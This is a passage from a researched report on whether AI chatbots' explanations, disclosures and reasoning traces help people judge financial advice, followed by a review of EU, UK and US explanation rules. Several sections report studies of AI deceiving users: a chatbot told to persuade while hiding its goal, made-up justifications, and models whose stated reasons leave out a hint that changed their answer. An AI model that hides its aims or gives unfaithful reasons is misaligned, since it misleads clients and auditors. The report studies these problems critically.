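### Disclosing the instructions

A fuller disclosure worked better in an experiment on political opinions. In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026) had 1,500 UK adults discuss one of 60 policy issues with a chatbot that argued for a particular position. Support for the position rose by 12.6 points on a 100-point scale among people who received no disclosure. A prominent label saying the content came from AI made no difference: support rose by 13.1 points among people who saw it. Nearly everyone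 already knew they were talking to a chatbot.

The third group saw the same label plus the chatbot's instructions, including the position to argue for, the method to use and the order to hide its goal. Their support rose by only 6.3 points. They rated the conversation as more manipulative and reported mentally arguing back more, but they did not end it early.

This disclosure halved the effect, while "Sponsored" labels barely reduced it. The two results are hard to compare directly because the topics and measures differed, but the content of the disclosures may also have mattered. A sponsored label leaves open the possibility that the chatbot would have recommended the book anyway, whereas an instruction to persuade someone while hiding the attempt is much harder to interpret charitably.

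In *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?*, Cain and Banker (2020) make a similar criticism of earlier experiments, arguing that disclosure works best in laboratories that make it unrealistically clear that the adviser is lying on purpose. Most conflicted advisers do not think of themselves as liars, and their disclosures do not admit to deception. A chatbot's prompt could be an exception, because it is a written record of what the firm wanted, which an auditor could inspect. But a firm that had to publish its prompts would presumably word them more carefully, and it could influence the chatbot through training instead.

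Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's chatbot also could not respond to the disclosure, because the server never received data on which group a person was in. The experiment therefore does not test the adviser's reaction to disclosure, which was so harmful in the coin-jar experiment.

The result also does not show that people judged the arguments better. Most policy issues have no agreed right answer, and the chatbot was supposed to persuade with facts and evidence, some of which may have been good reason for people to change their minds. The estimated effect of the disclosure was negative for all 60 issues. This could be because people scrutinised every argument more closely or because they discounted whatever the chatbot told them.

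### A general discount or a useful distinction

A disclosure can help a client separate good advice from bad only if its content differs between recommendations. Suppose a service makes 100 recommendations, 50 for its own funds and 50 for other firms' funds. Its recommendations are sound 70% of the time for its own funds and 95% of the time for other firms' funds. As in the earlier example, the client gains £100 when she follows sound advice and loses £300 when she follows unsound advice.

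A general notice that the firm has a conflict of interest leaves her with an average. Of the 100 recommendations, 82.5 are sound, so following them all is worth

$$82.5 \times £100 - 17.5 \times £300 = £3{,}000.$$

Following none is worth nothing, so she should keep following them all, and the notice has not helped her. If each recommendation states whether the fund is the firm's own, she can treat the two kinds differently. Following the 50 recommendations for the firm's own funds loses her £1,000 in total (35 × £100 − 15 × £300). She should ignore those and follow only the others, which are worth

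$$47.5 \times £100 - 2.5 \times £300 = £4{,}000.$$

She turns down 35 pieces of sound advice to avoid 15 unsound ones, which is worthwhile at these stakes. But the calculation assumes that she understands the notice and acts on it, which many of the book buyers did not do. It also assumes that the firm doesn't change its recommendations in response. A firm could earn the same money by recommending outside funds that pay it in a way the rule doesn't cover.

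### A proof that the software works

Information about quality might be more useful than information about motives, especially if it is certain. Formal verification provides a mathematical proof that a program has a stated property for every possible input, whereas ordinary testing checks only the cases someone tried. For a robo-advisor $f$ that turns a client's answers $x$ into a portfolio, the property might be

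$$\forall x:\ \text{RiskAverse}(x) \rightarrow \text{LowRisk}(f(x)).$$

If a client says she is averse to risk, the service never gives her a risky portfolio, whatever else she enters.

*Formal verification for roboadvisors* (Tausch, Wischnewski and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment in which 520 people in Germany were asked to imagine that they had inherited €100,000 and decide how much to let an adviser invest. One group had a robo-advisor with no quality check. A second group read that TÜV, a well-known German testing organisation, had certified the robo-advisor, and a third read that a mathematical proof guaranteed that it worked correctly. The fourth group had a certified human adviser.

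| Adviser | Average amount entrusted | Trust, out of 5 | Felt understanding of the adviser, out of 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robo-advisor, no check | €51,700 | 3.16 | 2.95 |
| Robo-advisor, certified | €54,500 | 3.06 | 3.16 |
| Robo-advisor, proved correct | €56,000 | 3.04 | 3.30 |
| Human, certified | €59,700 | 3.27 | 3.25 |

Neither the certificate nor the proof significantly changed trust or the amount people invested. People invested about €4,300 more on average when the robo-advisor came with a proof than when it didn't, but the 95% interval runs from roughly −€3,000 to +€12,000, so a moderate increase remains possible. The median investment was €65,000 with the proof and €50,000 without it, but this difference wasn't significant in a rank-based test either.

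The proof did make people feel they understood the robo-advisor better. They had read only that someone had verified the robo-advisor, and a short description of what that guarantees, so this may be another case of explanations giving an illusion of understanding.

Tausch and colleagues showed everyone the same kind of portfolio, so they did not compare good advice with bad, and the proof was fictional. A client relying on a real proof would need to know exactly what it covered. For example, the service that recorded a 30-year horizon for a woman who needed her deposit in three years could still have a valid proof that every portfolio matches the recorded horizon. She also could not learn from the proof whether a cheaper fund tracked the same index, unless the proved property included fees.

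Verification could still help clients, even those who have never heard of it. If a regulator required it and rejected services that failed, clients would get fewer unsuitable portfolios.

### How much can past performance tell her?

The adviser's past returns influenced the same participants far more than the proof had. Tausch and colleagues told a random half of them that the adviser had made 10% a year over five years, and the other half that it had lost 3% a year. The two groups then gave substantially different ratings of the adviser's trustworthiness and dependability.

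Some response is sensible, since poor advisers do tend to produce poorer results. But five years is a short record. Suppose two equally good advisers each have returns that vary from year to year with a standard deviation of 15 percentage points, independently of each other. The difference between their five-year averages then has a standard deviation of

$$15 \times \sqrt{\tfrac{2}{5}} \approx 9.5 \text{ points}.$$

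Luck alone would produce a gap of 13 points or more, like the one in the experiment, about one time in six. The participants had even weaker evidence, because they saw only one adviser and read in the story that its result was partly due to the state of the market. A client who moves her savings on that evidence may be leaving a good adviser whose results suffered because of the market.

Performance figures should work better when people can see from each outcome how good the advice was. In the last three rounds of the coin-jar experiment, everyone learned the true value of each jar after guessing. The estimators did no better. They earned $1.35 per jar, compared with $1.64 in the first three rounds, and the difference was not significant. But three rounds are very few, and the estimators got a randomly chosen adviser each time, so they could not learn whom to avoid.

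With a stated success rate, like the 90% figure in the lemonade-stand game, a client can judge a service without waiting for results, but she has to trust that the figure is accurate. Even an accurate figure can help her only to choose between services, not to decide which of a service's recommendations to follow.

### A person behind the advice

People in the verification study entrusted an average of about €5,600 more to the human than to the robo-advisors. In *My Advisor, Her AI and Me*, Yang, Bauer and colleagues (2025) studied how human involvement affected real customers at one of Germany's largest savings banks. They built a machine learning model that gave advice on investing in personal loans. Bankers then reviewed its advice and had the final say. The bankers changed the recommendations considerably, but the average quality stayed about the same.

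The researchers next invited customers visiting a branch to invest money that the study provided. Customers first decided alone, then received advice from a randomly assigned source and decided again. One group received the model's advice. Another received the bankers' version and learned that a banker and an AI had produced it together. A third received the bankers' version described only as human advice.

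Customers followed joint advice from a banker and an AI more closely than advice from the AI alone, especially for riskier loans. They followed the joint advice about equally closely whether or not they knew that AI had been involved, which suggests that they weren't responding to the combination of human and machine skills. In a further online experiment, a banker's involvement made people feel more comfortable with the decision but didn't make them expect better advice. This suggests that emotional trust explains why people followed the joint advice more closely.

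The bankers changed the recommendations as well as adding their names, so the comparison with pure AI advice doesn't fully isolate the effect of the names. If the bankers' versions were easier to accept, some of the extra agreement would have come from the content. The online experiment makes it less likely that the content explains the whole result.

Customers earned more because they followed more of the joint advice, which fits the view that greater compliance helps when the advice is good. But this is not evidence that they became better at telling good recommendations from bad ones. Customers relied more on the advice when a banker was involved, although its average quality was no higher, and their comfort came from the source of the advice. They might well feel the same comfort about a recommendation that the banker should have stopped.

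Researchers could test this by planting errors in the advice and separately varying whether a banker reviews it and whether customers are told about the review. If the bankers caught the errors, customers would benefit without having to judge the advice themselves. If the bankers missed the errors, customers who knew about the review might be the most likely to follow the bad advice.

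## Do the findings carry over to general AI assistants?

When someone asks ChatGPT where to put their savings, the same model writes both the recommendation and the reasons for it. Most of the financial experiments instead tested explanations such as a chart, a factor table or a scripted message attached to a separate calculation. Their results apply to assistants only to the extent that both kinds of explanation affect people similarly.

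### A chart of a rule and a paragraph of text

| | The French robo-advisor's chart | A general assistant's paragraph |
|---|---|---|
| Where it comes from | A known scoring rule | Text generated by the model |
| Is it faithful? | Yes, to the rule, though it shows averages for everyone with the client's score | Sometimes, but a reader cannot tell |
| Can the client question it? | No | Yes, as often as she likes |
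| Can she check the answer? | Only an extreme mismatch | Often for a fee or a date, rarely for a portfolio |

Many users don't realise that the reasons an assistant gives may not be the ones that produced its answer. Kim, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, watched 16 people solve factual and arithmetic problems with ChatGPT. Nine thought its responses explained, more or less faithfully, how it had reached its answers. Three people who knew a lot about language models firmly rejected this.

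Being able to ask questions should be an advantage of general assistants. In the same study, participants tried each problem again and could now use prompts such as asking ChatGPT why its answer might be wrong. They gave the same final answer in 44 of 47 cases. In the other three they replaced a wrong answer with a right one, twice because ChatGPT answered correctly the second time. Their confidence rose in 19 cases and fell in eight. Because so few people took part, this is only weak evidence that questioning an assistant reassures people more often than it corrects them.

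### Explanations of right and wrong answers

Kim and colleagues then ran a preregistered experiment with 308 American adults. Each person answered eight factual questions with help from a fictitious assistant called Theta, which was wrong half the time. The researchers varied whether Theta's answer came with an explanation written by GPT-4o and whether it came with links to sources.

| What came with the answer | Agreed with right answers | Agreed with wrong answers |
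|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% |
| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% |
| Both | 79.9% | 76.9% |

People agreed more with bare wrong answers than with bare right ones because the researchers had picked questions that most people in a pilot got wrong. An explanation alone raised agreement by 11 points when Theta was right and by about 5 when it was wrong. The larger increase for right answers could mean that explanations helped people a little in distinguishing right answers from wrong ones. But the difference between the increases has a rough 95% interval from −3 to +16 points, so the result is also compatible with explanations making people agree more whether or not Theta was right.

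The explanations also made people less inclined to ask follow-up questions. When Theta gave a wrong answer without an explanation, 65% wrote a question they would have liked to ask it next, compared with 28% when the wrong answer came with an explanation. Clients can question an assistant, which is its great advantage over a chart, but the assistant's own explanation seems to remove much of their wish to do so.

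For a good assistant, this may still be a fair bargain. Compared with sources alone, adding an explanation raised correct decisions by 6.5 points when Theta was right and lowered them by 8.7 when it was wrong. If $p$ is the share of answers that are right, the explanation increases correct decisions overall when

$$6.5\,p > 8.7\,(1-p), \quad\text{that is,}\quad p > 0.57.$$

Current assistants would meet that threshold on many factual questions. But the calculation weights all mistakes equally, and a ruinous pension transfer does more harm than an error about the population of Brazil.

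Deliberately misleading explanations can do more damage. In *Deceptive AI systems that give explanations are more convincing than honest AI* (Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2024), 1,192 people rated how true statements were on a five-point scale, then saw an AI's verdict and revised their ratings. When the AI called a false headline true, belief in it rose by 0.71 points. A made-up justification added another 0.32 points. People who scored well on a test of reflective thinking were no better protected.

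Danry and colleagues also report that deceptive explanations changed people's ratings more than honest ones did. That comparison is less convincing, because the size of the change depends on where people start. If someone already leans towards the truth, her rating can move much further towards a deceptive explanation than towards an honest one.

One hopeful result is that false headlines gained 0.35 points less belief when the justification did not logically support the verdict. "This fund will beat the market because the same manager has run it since 2010" has the same flaw, since the reason could be true and the prediction false. But GPT-3, a far weaker model than today's, wrote the explanations in the study, and newer models probably make this mistake less often.

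Written reasons may also persuade more than other formats. In Yao's (2026) master's thesis, *How XAI Explanation Formats Influence Human Judgment in AI-Assisted Misinformation Evaluation*, people judged short news items with an AI's help. They ended up agreeing with about 61% of the AI's wrong verdicts, whether or not they also saw the words that had most influenced the AI.

### Do sources protect people?

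In Kim and colleagues' experiment, adding sources alone raised agreement with right answers by 6 points and lowered agreement with wrong ones by 10. This is some of the better evidence that adding something to an answer can improve people's judgement. It fits the verification argument, since a reader can check an answer against a reliable source more easily than research the question herself.

Yet 189 of the 308 participants never opened a source. When Theta was wrong, people who opened at least one source gave the right answer 37% of the time, compared with 24% for those who opened none. The people who opened sources may have been more careful to begin with. Even so, they were usually wrong when Theta was, although the sources were real and mostly accurate.

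Three of the twelve explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves. One stated that more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, then gave populations of 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for South America, which is about half. People agreed with the answers 70% of the time when the explanation contradicted itself and 83% when it was consistent. The contradictions arose by chance on particular questions, so the comparison is not randomised, but it does suggest that many readers will miss an error they could find with a single division.

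The citations that assistants give in everyday use are less dependable than the ones in this experiment. *Search Arena* (2025) found that users of search-based assistants prefer answers with more citations, so a firm that competes for users has a reason to add links whether or not they support the text. *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (2026) found that a chatbot's citation rate was a poor predictor of its accuracy.

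The subject of the question probably matters too. In *Trust Me on This* (Łajewska and Balog, 2026), naming sources raised trust in answers to factual and technical questions, but people largely ignored sources for subjective ones. A question about a fund's fee is factual, but whether to hold 60% or 70% in shares is partly a matter of taste.

People who doubt an assistant do not always use its answers differently. *PaperTrail* (2026) tested an interface that matched each claim in a model's answer to evidence in research papers. The 26 participants trusted the model less with this interface than with an ordinary one, but did not rely on it significantly less.

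Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026), in *When Should I Trust This?*, showed 5,151 American adults a screenshot of a chatbot's answer about a houseplant, a physics problem or a blood-pressure drug. Participants could not open the sources in a screenshot, so the experiment tested only the effect of seeing them. They rated the answer's accuracy on a five-point scale. Right answers averaged 3.78 and wrong ones 3.63, although one wrong answer recommended a starting dose five times the correct one. Some participants also saw a statement that the chatbot's confidence was high or low, which the researchers had assigned without regard to accuracy. Average ratings differed by 0.15 points between high and low confidence, about the same as between right and wrong answers.

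### Showing people the model's reasoning

Many current models write out intermediate steps before they answer. Some services show users this text, called a reasoning trace, and others show a summary. In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) asked 125 high-school graduates to judge a model's answers to hard science and mathematics problems. Half of the answers were wrong, and few participants could have solved the problems themselves.

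| What came with the answer | Accepted right answers | Accepted wrong answers | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% | 6.2 points |
| Reasoning trace | 75.0% | 54.0% | 21.0 points |
| Summary of the trace | 66.0% | 51.0% | 15.0 points |
| Argument for the answer | 74.0% | 58.0% | 16.0 points |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% | 20.8 points |

In Palod and colleagues' experiment, people who saw a trace accepted wrong answers as often as people who saw no explanation, but accepted many more right ones. The gap between how often they accepted right and wrong answers was as wide as it was for people who saw arguments on both sides. These results don't support as sharp a contrast as Palod and colleagues draw when they conclude that traces persuade people without informing them and that only two-sided arguments improved their judgement. But with 25 people in each group,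 the improvement from a trace has a 95% interval of roughly −4 to +34 points, so the experiment is too small to rank the formats.

Earlier work gives some support for presenting both sides. In 2024, Si and colleagues reported that language models' explanations help people verify claims except when the explanations are wrong but convincing. Palod and colleagues' two-sided arguments resemble the contrasting explanations in that work. An assistant that argued against its own fund recommendation might help a client, but a firm paid by the fund would have little reason to build one.

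Whether participants found a trace helpful was a poor guide to how well they judged the answers. When they found it helpful, they accepted 87% of the answers and judged 56% of the answers correctly, compared with 36% and 67% when they found it unhelpful.

Lim, Shin and Hong (2026), in *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?*, showed 50 people reasoning by OpenAI's GPT-5 in six formats, some of it with a planted error. Participants preferred reasoning that began with a plan or divided the problem into parts. But they found errors more reliably in a simple sequence of steps, and more often mistook correct reasoning for wrong in the formats they preferred. Similarly, in the FCA's credit study, the people who saw the lender's rule were happier with their information but made worse judgements.

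### How researchers test faithfulness

None of these experiments shows whether the stated reasons produced the answer. The usual test plants a known influence and looks for it in the explanation. Applied to a fund recommendation, it would run like this:

1. Ask the assistant to choose between two funds, and record its choice.
2. Ask again with one addition, such as "my brother thinks Fund B is better".
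3. Keep the cases in which the choice switches to Fund B.
4. Count how many of those explanations mention the brother.

If the assistant switches its recommendation and then cites only Fund B's fees, its explanation leaves out what changed its answer, even if everything it says about the fees is true.

Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, ran this kind of test on 12 open-weight reasoning models, using 498 multiple-choice questions on academic subjects. When a planted hint changed the answer, the model's reasoning acknowledged the hint between 39.7% and 89.9% of the time, depending on the model. Chen and colleagues (2025) found rates of 25% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39% for DeepSeek-R1. When the hint played on the models' tendency to agree with people, the models in Young's test acknowledged it only 53.9% of the time. This kind of influence is likely to be common in financial conversations, because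 clients often have a favourite fund before they ask.

The final answers users see may be less complete than the reasoning behind them. In a keyword search, Young found acknowledgements of hints in about 87.5% of the reasoning texts but only 28.6% of the final answers. Young suggests that models recognise the influence and suppress it. A simpler explanation is that final answers are shorter and leave most things out, and that a keyword search also counts reasoning that mentions a hint only to dismiss it. The reason makes little difference to the client, because the answer she reads omits the influence either way.

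These rates are uncertain. Young reports that three ways of scoring the same 10,276 cases gave results up to 12.9 percentage points apart. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) raises the more basic problem that removing a comma from a question can change a model's answer. So if an answer changes after someone adds the brother's opinion, the opinion may not be the cause. A careful tester would run each version of the question many times and compare the effect of adding the opinion with that of an irrelevant edit.

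A different test asks whether the explanation helps an observer predict what the model will do next. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, gave models a description of a person and a question, such as whether she earned more than $50,000 a year. Other models then predicted the first model's answer for a similar person who differed in one or two facts, once with its explanation and once without. The measure is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation delivers:

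$$\text{normalised gain}=\frac{\text{accuracy with explanation}-\text{accuracy without}}{1-\text{accuracy without}}.$$

If predictions are right 75% of the time without the explanation and 80% with it, the gain is 5 of a possible 25 percentage points, or 20%.

Across 18 models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, the gain in prediction from explanations ranged from 11% to 37%. A model's own explanation was also more useful for prediction than one from another model that gave the same answer, even a stronger model. This result counts against the argument in *From Plausible to Actionable* that self-explanations are unlikely to be genuine introspection because models have no access to the processes that produce their answers. Still, 5% to 15% of explanations, depending on the model, led every predictor to the wrong conclusion. The predictors were language models, so a person might learn less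 from the same text.

The two kinds of result are compatible. An assistant could accurately tell a client that her long investment horizon favours shares, which would help people predict its advice to similar clients. The same explanation could leave out that the assistant chose this particular fund because she had praised it.

A client can also ask what would have to change for the assistant to recommend something else. *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries* (2025) concludes that such answers are unreliable and describes how to test them. The tester makes the suggested change and asks again in a new conversation, so that the earlier answer can't influence the new one. For the same reason, a client who deletes a debt from her description to see whether it mattered should start a new conversation.

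### Unfaithful explanations and unusable ones

An explanation can fail because it misstates what produced the advice or because the client cannot use it to judge the advice, and fixing one problem does not fix the other.

An explanation can help a client check a recommendation even if it is unfaithful to how the assistant chose it. Suppose an assistant picks a cheap index fund over another fund only because the client listed it first, then justifies the choice by giving both funds' fees. The client can still confirm from the fees that the fund is cheaper. But she could do nothing with a faithful explanation that an assistant had weighed the correlations between eleven assets over ten years.

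Faithfulness matters most when the client relies on the reasons later. Suppose the assistant tells her that it based its choice on her 30-year horizon. She will then expect different advice when her plans change, but if the horizon had no influence, she will be mistaken about when to ask again.

A developer or an auditor can run thousands of altered questions to find out whether an assistant reports what influenced its advice, but a client can't. A high score on such a faithfulness test doesn't show whether clients can use the explanation, which has to be tested in experiments on people.

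### When the assistant acts first

All of this assumes that the client reads the reasons before she decides. Some assistants now carry out tasks themselves, including making purchases through accounts the user has connected. If a user lets an assistant buy things without asking first, she may read its reasons only after it has spent the money.

The explanation is worth less to the client once the agent has bought the fund. Suppose a bad fund would cost her £300 and choosing one herself would take £60 worth of her time. If the agent is right nine times in ten, checking its advice before the purchase is worth up to £24, or 96 minutes of her time at £15 an hour. If selling the fund afterwards would cost her £150 in charges and tax, catching a mistake after the purchase saves only £90, and checking is worth £9, or 36 minutes. If she can't undo the purchase at all, the explanation can only help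 her decide whether to trust the agent next time.

Experiments with simpler software suggest that people often let automatic actions stand, as the lemonade-stand players and the investors in the ten-week trial did. No one seems to have tested what happens when an agent has already bought the wrong fund and explains the purchase well.

An agent's final explanation can also omit the step that went wrong. If it searched for funds, looked at only three and bought the cheapest of those, "I chose the fund with the lowest fee" describes its last step correctly but leaves out the search, where the error was. But an agent's actions leave records that advice does not. A user can check "I bought £2,000 of Fund B and paid a £10 charge" against her bank statement, and she can look through a list of the funds the agent considered for one that is missing.

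### Which results transfer?

The finding most likely to carry over is that fluent reasons can lead people to follow bad advice as well as good. In the fund experiment, a general model promoted either fund persuasively, but the experiment did not separate the effect of its reasons from that of its recommendation. Kim and colleagues did separate them, using factual questions, and found that reasons made people more likely to agree with both right and wrong answers. It is also safe to assume that satisfaction will be a poor measure of whether an assistant's explanations protect people, since it misled participants in studies of credit decisions, exam problems and planted errors in reasoning.

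Checkable facts should also help users of general assistants judge advice, but only if the assistant states them. When a robo-advisor displays the wrong investment horizon, the client can object. If an assistant never asked about her horizon, her best protection would be to notice that the explanation leaves it out, which is probably much harder than spotting a false entry. None of these experiments planted an omission of that kind.

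The French trial's null result should not reassure anyone about assistants, because the trial tested a chart of averages that contained no argument, shown to people who mostly knew what they wanted. The credit study's results for factor tables and rules also don't apply directly, because an assistant has no fixed rule to display. If an assistant generates a plausible list of criteria, people may tick them off as participants did with the lender's rule, but this is a guess.

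Researchers will need new experiments in any case to measure how large these effects are with general assistants. The studies led by Kim, Danry and Palod all made the AI wrong about half the time, and none let people converse with it. A client whose assistant has been right about her last forty questions may read its reasons far less carefully than someone in her first ten minutes with Theta. A useful study would give people such an assistant for several weeks, have it occasionally choose a dominated fund, and randomly vary whether they see its reasons before the purchase, after it or not at all.

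## What should explanation rules require?

A lender that rejects an application and an adviser that recommends a fund may both have to explain themselves, but for different purposes. The rejected applicant cannot overrule the lender, so she needs reasons that let her contest the decision or correct the record behind it. The investor can ignore the recommendation, so he needs an explanation that helps him decide whether to follow it. Calls for AI to "explain itself" often combine these two duties, although most existing laws cover only one of them.

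### Explaining a decision about a person

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts decisions that software makes alone and that have legal or similarly serious effects on someone. An organisation may still make such decisions if, for example, a contract requires it or the person has explicitly consented, but it must then let that person state their case, have a human intervene and contest the result. Article 15 lets people see the personal data an organisation holds on them and, for these decisions, obtain "meaningful information about the logic involved".

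In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (February 2025), the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) decided what that phrase means. A mobile operator had refused a customer a contract costing €10 a month because an automated assessment by the credit-scoring company Dun & Bradstreet rated her credit as too poor. Dun & Bradstreet told her that it had given certain social and demographic data "equal weighting". But the score it disclosed to her indicated very good credit, so its explanation could not account for the refusal.

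An expert appointed by a Vienna court thought the woman who had been scored should receive the scoring formula and the value she had been given for each factor. The CJEU held that neither a complex formula nor a detailed account of every step would be enough, because neither is concise and intelligible. The company has to explain the procedure and principles it "actually applied" in a way that lets her understand which of her data it used. A national court could accept an explanation of how far different data would have changed the result. If the company claims that the information includes a trade secret, it must show that information to a regulator or court, which decides how much of it she may see.

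The ruling therefore requires an explanation that is both faithful and usable. The ruling fits the experiments fairly well. In the FCA's credit study, people caught fewer errors when they saw the exact rule. The loan experiment gave weak evidence for counterfactuals, which resemble the explanation the Court suggested.

The CJEU held in 2023 that a credit score itself counts as the automated decision when a lender "draws strongly" on it, according to *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects*, a briefing by the law firm Arthur Cox.

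Article 86 of the EU AI Act also covers decisions that a person makes using AI. Someone adversely affected can ask the organisation for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the AI's role and the main elements of the decision (Mishcon de Reya, *Article 86 Right to Explanation of Individual Decision-Making*). The right applies only to listed high-risk uses, which include assessing someone's creditworthiness but not recommending investments.

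It is unclear whether people can use this right yet. The National Law Review reports that a July 2026 amendment moved the start date for these high-risk systems from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. But according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, the delay covers Chapter III, sections 1 to 3. The European Commission's *Article 86* page places the right in Chapter IX. On a literal reading, then, the right has applied since August 2026. A lender could reply that the rules for classifying a system as high-risk are in the delayed chapter, so no system counts as high-risk yet.

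Since the 1970s, American lenders have had to give reasons for rejecting a consumer's application. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act and its Regulation B require a lender to state its specific reasons or tell the applicant that she can ask for them, generally within 30 days of receiving a complete application. The lender cannot just write that she failed to reach a qualifying score. It must give the reasons it actually used, but it need not explain how each counted against her. For example, it can write "length of residence" without stating the figure it used, so she has to guess whether that figure was right.

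### Explaining advice to a person

The EU's second Markets in Financial Instruments Directive (MiFID II) has applied since January 2018. It requires a firm that advises a retail client on investments to give her a suitability report, normally before she buys. The report sets out the advice and explains how it fits her objectives and circumstances, including how long she wants to invest, her knowledge and experience, her attitude to risk and her capacity to bear losses. Using an algorithm does not reduce the firm's responsibility. The UK kept similar rules after leaving the EU.

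A firm can meet much of this duty with a standard written rationale. The most useful part of the report may be the client's own details, which she can check.

The UK's Consumer Duty, which has applied to products on sale since July 2023, comes closer to requiring evidence that explanations work. Firms must communicate in a way that supports informed decisions. Where appropriate, they must test communications before using them and then monitor whether they support good outcomes. But firms have considerable freedom to choose how they test. If a firm only asked clients whether a rationale was clear and helpful, the text could score very well even if it made clients worse at spotting bad advice.

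### Which duties reach a general assistant?

| Duty | Who owes it | Does it apply when someone asks an assistant about money? |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR: explain an automated decision | The organisation that decides | Not usually, because the user makes the decision |
| GDPR: give access to personal data | Any organisation that controls the data | Yes, on request |
| AI Act, Article 86 | The organisation using a listed high-risk system | No, though it could apply to a lender that bases a decision on an assistant's output |
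| US adverse-action notice | The lender | No |
| Suitability report | An authorised investment firm | Only if such a firm provides the advice |
| Consumer Duty | A firm the FCA regulates | Only if such a firm provides the service |

The first row is harder to apply to agents that act for the user. If an assistant buys a fund without asking her, software alone has arguably made a decision with serious effects on her. The CJEU's rulings concerned credit scores, so they do not settle whether Article 22 covers an agent she chose to use.

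The gap in the last two rows is a central concern of *The Mills Review* (Mills, 2026), a study of AI in retail finance commissioned by the FCA's board. In the UK, a firm needs authorisation to give regulated advice, meaning a personal recommendation based on someone's circumstances. General assistants may now give highly personal recommendations without authorisation, while regulated firms report that the rules restrict them from offering similar help. Mills expects this boundary to come under strain as soon as AI makes recommendations, even while the user still decides. The Consumer Duty should cope with that stage, but it will probably be harder to apply when AI prepares or takes actions itself.

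Mills recommended that the FCA review general-purpose models within three to six months of July 2026, then decide whether to change its guidance, ask the government to change the regulatory boundary, or leave things as they are. EconoTimes' *UK Regulator Urges AI Providers to Clarify Financial Advice Limits* (2026) reports that in October the FCA held that general chatbots fall outside its remit and that tools built to give financial advice probably fall inside it. Professional Adviser's *FCA stands firm on not advocating for legislative change on AI* (2026) reports that an FCA official also ruled out campaigning for new legislation. The solicitor Fatchett (2026), in *Is the FCA ignoring an obvious breach of the regulatory perimeter?*, argues that the FCA's view that general chatbots fall outside its remit deserves serious scrutiny.

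For now, the FCA has asked AI providers for "clear, proportionate and consistent disclaimers", with no deadline. These could correct the mistaken belief that financial information from AI is regulated. EconoTimes reports that 44% of the younger respondents believed this in a July 2026 survey of UK adults aged 18 to 40 who had investments or were considering them. But the disclaimers would be the same for good and bad recommendations, so they would not help people tell them apart.

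### Reasons to explain that do not depend on reliance

Explanations can be worth requiring even if they never improve anyone's judgement of advice. In the Austrian case, the operator refused the customer rather than advising her. She needed to know why so that she could challenge the refusal, and the CJEU said that enabling such challenges was the main purpose of the right to an explanation.

Contesting decisions also works with far fewer alert people than judging advice does. Suppose a faulty rule wrongly rejects 500 applicants, and each has only a 1% chance of reading the explanation, seeing the fault and complaining. If they act independently, the chance that at least one complains is

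$$1-0.99^{500}\approx 99.3\%.$$

If the lender then has to correct the rule for everyone, one careful reader protects the other 499 people. But other readers can't protect an investor who misses a bad recommendation if the adviser's mistake affected only her. So the low detection rates in the experiments are a much more serious objection to explanations of advice than to explanations of decisions that follow a common rule.

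An explanation also commits a firm to an account of what it did. If the firm writes that it chose a portfolio because of a client's 30-year horizon, but her questionnaire shows three years, she or an ombudsman can later prove the mistake. The firm can't invent a better reason after the market has fallen. This works even if she files the report unread. It will matter more as AI agents make purchases, because regulated firms and their senior managers remain responsible when they use such agents. The regulator made this point in November, according to Professional Adviser's *FCA warning on agentic AI* (2026).

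The reasons a chatbot gives can omit what changed its answer, so an auditor also needs the client's data, the firm's instructions to the model, the model version, the funds it considered and any payments linked to them. Most of this information would be useless to the client on the day she invests. The CJEU's treatment of trade secrets is a good precedent because it lets a regulator or court inspect material that the affected person may not receive.

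Respect is the hardest of these reasons to measure, but it is a good one. An institution that refuses someone a loan has used its power over her, and she is entitled to be treated as a person who can understand and respond to its reasons, even if the decision was right and she has no grounds for appeal. The argument is weaker for advice, which she can ignore, but an adviser who recommends what to do with her savings and won't say why still treats her badly.

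None of this justifies a false explanation. A made-up reason gives the customer nothing real to contest and misleads the auditor, and using one to reassure her is disrespectful. A service could honor a right to reasons without putting a persuasive paragraph beside the "Buy" button. It could show a few facts that she can check before she decides, and provide its fuller reasoning whenever she asks.

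### Four possible requirements for assistants

The simplest rule would require assistants to give reasons for financial recommendations. It would change little, because they usually do so already, and any fluent paragraph would satisfy it. In the experiment with the Theta assistant, reasons made people more likely to agree with an answer whether it was right or wrong. The rule would do more for accountability if it also required the reasons to be accurate, as Regulation B does for lenders. No provider can yet promise accurate reasons for every answer, but an auditor could test how often an assistant cites facts that made no difference to its recommendation. A provider could then be held liable if its assistant's reasons were persistently misleading.

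Requiring an assistant to **show the data and sources it used** has better support. Most people caught the false debt record, which they could check, and sources seemed to help people judge Theta's answers. Most participants never opened a source, though, so the important facts should appear in the answer itself:

"I assumed you will need this money in 30 years. You haven't mentioned any debts, so I took none into account. I compared three funds. This one costs about £240 in the first year, and the cheapest costs about £40."

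The sentence about debts is included in case the assistant never asked about them. Researchers have not yet tested whether such a statement leads people to provide the missing information. Clients would probably not read a long list of assumptions, so a rule should specify a few that matter most, such as when the client needs the money, what she owes, what the product costs and how many alternatives the assistant considered. The GDPR's right of access is a poor substitute, because the client has to request her data and the organisation normally has a month to reply.

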